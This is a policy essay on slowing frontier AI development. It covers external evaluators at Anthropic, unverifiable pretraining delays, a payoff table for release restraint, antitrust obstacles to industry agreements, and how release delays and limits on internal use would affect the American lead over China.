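METR's earlier work at Anthropic shows both what access can produce and how much readers must take on trust. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR reached this useful disagreement with access to a private version of the report. In its assessment of research speed, it listed the important evidence it could and could not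 discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are but can't judge the missing evidence. ETV Bharat quotes McCandlish as saying that this assessment began well before the embedded evaluator programme and is separate from it, so it does not show how the new arrangement will work.

Companies have some reason to be careful, because an evaluator who visits several of them could carry valuable methods from one to another, even by accident. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. A government could reduce the problem by licensing evaluators and penalising leaks. It could also choose the evaluators, which Anthropic and OpenAI currently do themselves.

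### The delay that outsiders cannot confirm

The Tech Trenches blogger objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm its pretraining delay. The objection also applies to the end of the delay, since the company decides when its safety work is good enough. In the essay announcing the delay, Amodei partly agrees with the principle, warning against relying entirely on big technology companies to regulate themselves.

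Anthropic's share prospectus is still the best evidence on the other side. In it, Anthropic listed the delay among the risks to investors, said the delay was to protect the weights from theft, and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Anthropic had little reason to invent a delay there, since the disclosure might have put investors off.

But the prospectus shows only that Anthropic had decided on a delay by late October. It doesn't show that the run would have been ready in November, or that it will not start before January. An evaluator inside the company could check the start date fairly easily, because a pretraining run occupies many chips for a long time. The original plan is harder to check, because a company can always claim that it would have moved faster. Anthropic could address this by giving METR its training schedule at the start of each quarter,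 before deciding on any delay.

### What restraint costs a company

The basic problem, as Rodriguez describes it, is that a company holding a model back can lose customers, investors and researchers to competitors that release better ones. All the companies might prefer a slower industry, but none wants to slow down first.

Suppose Larkfield and a rival each have a new model and are deciding whether to hold it back for two months of tests. Holding back costs a company $10 million in delayed sales. If only one company holds back, it also loses $40 million in business to the other. Each company that holds back provides a benefit worth $7.5 million to each of the two, because testing makes a disaster that would hurt the whole industry less likely. The table shows Larkfield's result in millions of dollars.

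| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield waits | +5 | −42.5 |
| Larkfield releases | +47.5 | 0 |

Larkfield does $42.5 million better by releasing than by waiting, whatever its rival does, and the same is true of the rival. So both release and gain nothing, although each would have gained $5 million if both had waited.

A rule that applies to every company changes this if the penalty is large enough. If the regulator catches every violation, any fine above $42.5 million makes waiting the better choice. If it catches only half, the fine has to exceed $85 million, and if it catches a tenth, $425 million. Poor verification therefore makes it harder for any rule to survive competition, because companies may not believe their rivals are obeying it.

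The example concerns a delay to public release, whereas Anthropic's 14-day wait doesn't stop it from selling a new model, so the rule should lose it few customers at first. It would lose customers later if its next model arrived after a competitor's. Anthropic has also experienced the more immediate loss from delaying a release. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that holding Mythos back from February to June had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

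Amodei still thinks competition can reward restraint, an idea he calls a Race to the Top. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators fits this account, but its terms are weaker, which suggests that a rival may copy the announcement more readily than the practice. Mowshowitz objects that by trying to lead, Anthropic also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, even though by Amodei's own account a company can set an example from second place.

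Autumn 2026 doesn't clearly test either view, because Anthropic kept releasing products. It launched Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Google made Gemini 4 Argon generally available on 13 October, while OpenAI had stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra and briefly paused training. Any loss from delaying a pretraining run from November to January will appear only when the resulting model would otherwise have gone on sale. Anthropic could lose business sooner from its hold on the general release of some newer models.

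A common rule can also favour the leading companies. The Tech Trenches blogger argues that Anthropic, fresh from an $81 billion share offering, can easily afford government tests, an embedded evaluator and a 90-day wait, while a smaller company trying to reach the frontier would face the same costs with much less money. This is a good reason to limit paperwork and pay for the testing with public money, but a weaker objection to the wait itself, since a small company's powerful model may be just as dangerous.

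### Agreements between companies

American antitrust law makes it risky for the companies to agree on a waiting period among themselves. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to release products later could look like one.

An agreement between competitors can break competition law even if it is meant to protect the public. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. European law also restricts what competitors may agree. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

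Neither case settles how a court would treat an AI safety agreement. The carmakers agreed to hold back a technology that reduced harm, whereas AI companies would hold back one that might cause it. A court might accept a narrow technical standard, such as a shared test for escape attempts, more readily than a shared release date. The uncertainty alone may lead company lawyers to reject an agreement.

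Each company can still adopt a waiting period independently, as Anthropic did, and publish the terms for others to copy. Companies can also lobby together for a law. If Congress then requires the waiting period, the companies are following a law rather than a private agreement. Pachocki's proposal for common limits on perplexity would need more care, because it relies on developers promising one another not to exceed them.

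### What a delay would do to the American lead over China

American law cannot bind companies in China. In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, published an analysis of what would happen if the United States slowed down alone. It estimates that Chinese models are about six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not follow American work.

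The first estimate relies on the research group Epoch AI, which found an average gap of about seven months between American and Chinese public releases. ChinaTalk's writer thinks the real lead is about two months longer, because American companies often keep their best models internal for longer. The second estimate comes mainly from the Institute for Progress. Leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which by past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. The institute estimates that distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers, closes about half of that gap.

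These figures imply that each doubling of computing power is worth about 3.25 months, since sixteen is four doublings. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI, says the benefit of distillation is equivalent to having four times as many chips. That is two doublings, or 6.5 months, which matches the institute's estimate. But evidence on distillation is scarce, and the calculation assumes that past trends will continue.

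ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind a leader. Besides using distillation, Chinese companies can copy methods that others have shown to work, or wait for specialised training data to get cheaper. If American companies released their models later, the companies following them would have less to copy.

The table extends this argument, using 6.5 months as the present gap and 13.5 months as the gap without drafting. It assumes that Chinese companies can follow a model only after its release, but could match it unaided 13.5 months after American companies finish it.

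| Extra delay before American release | Chinese lag behind what American companies have internally | Chinese lag behind what the public can use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 3 months | 9.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 6 months | 12.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 12 months | 13.5 months | 1.5 months |

With a delay of three or six months, customers would see the same gap as before while the real American lead grew. A year's delay would remove most of the advantage that customers see. The table is too favourable to delays, because ideas also spread before a release through spies, published research and conversations between engineers. ChinaTalk concludes more cautiously that release delays would probably sustain the true gap and might widen it.

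The result also depends on how well companies can prevent distillation by other means. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. If that lasts, Chinese companies will collect less data from each release, so delaying one will deprive them of less. But even when customers can't see an agent's reasoning, they still see the actions it takes when it writes code, and a competitor can train on those actions.

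### Limits on internal use

A law that only postponed launches would not affect American research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and its researchers were using unreleased models while customers had weaker ones.

A limit on internal use has nearly the opposite effect. If Larkfield can sell a finished model immediately but must wait 60 days before using it for research, Chinese companies can start learning from it before Larkfield's own researchers do. Larkfield can refuse Chinese customers, but ChinaTalk describes a large grey market that resells access to Claude through foreign proxies.

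ChinaTalk expects restrictions on computing power or on automated AI research to shrink the American lead, but probably not eliminate it. By the 3.25-month rule, halving American computing power would reduce the lead from computing power from 13 months to 9.75. A follower that depends on the leader's work will also slow down somewhat when the leader does. ChinaTalk suggests pairing these restrictions with release delays, so that followers have less to copy while American research slows.

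### The case against slowing down alone

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, made the opposing argument. 80,000 Hours quotes him as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." On this view, China will not slow down in return, and an authoritarian government could end up with the most powerful technology in history. Amodei accepts part of the argument, writing in his first essay on pacing that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead".

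Estimates of how much a wait would slow AI development give this argument some support. In the AI Futures model, a 60- to 90-day wait delays full automation of AI research by about two months, and Gould and Bostock found that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days. If China did not slow down at all, the first delay would use up about a third of a 6.5-month lead, and the second nearly two-thirds. A lost lead might also be harder to regain once AI does most of the research.

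Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, thinks that Americans exaggerate the danger of losing their lead to China. China lacks advanced chips and cannot make up for them with electricity, though it generates about twice as much as the United States. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025, so there is no general exodus of talent. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be to slow down safely, nobody had a clear answer.

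Export controls could matter more than a short wait. According to 80,000 Hours, American chips will supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, much of it rented abroad. Anyone who thinks every month counts has a strong reason to restrict those chips, but 80,000 Hours notes that Sacks pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales while he was in government. His position on chip sales doesn't make his argument about the lead wrong.

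Congress could also answer Qian's question in the law, by suspending the wait if the measured American lead fell below, say, four months. Public launches understate that lead, so the measurement would have to include unreleased models. It would therefore depend on the same evaluators who check whether companies are waiting.
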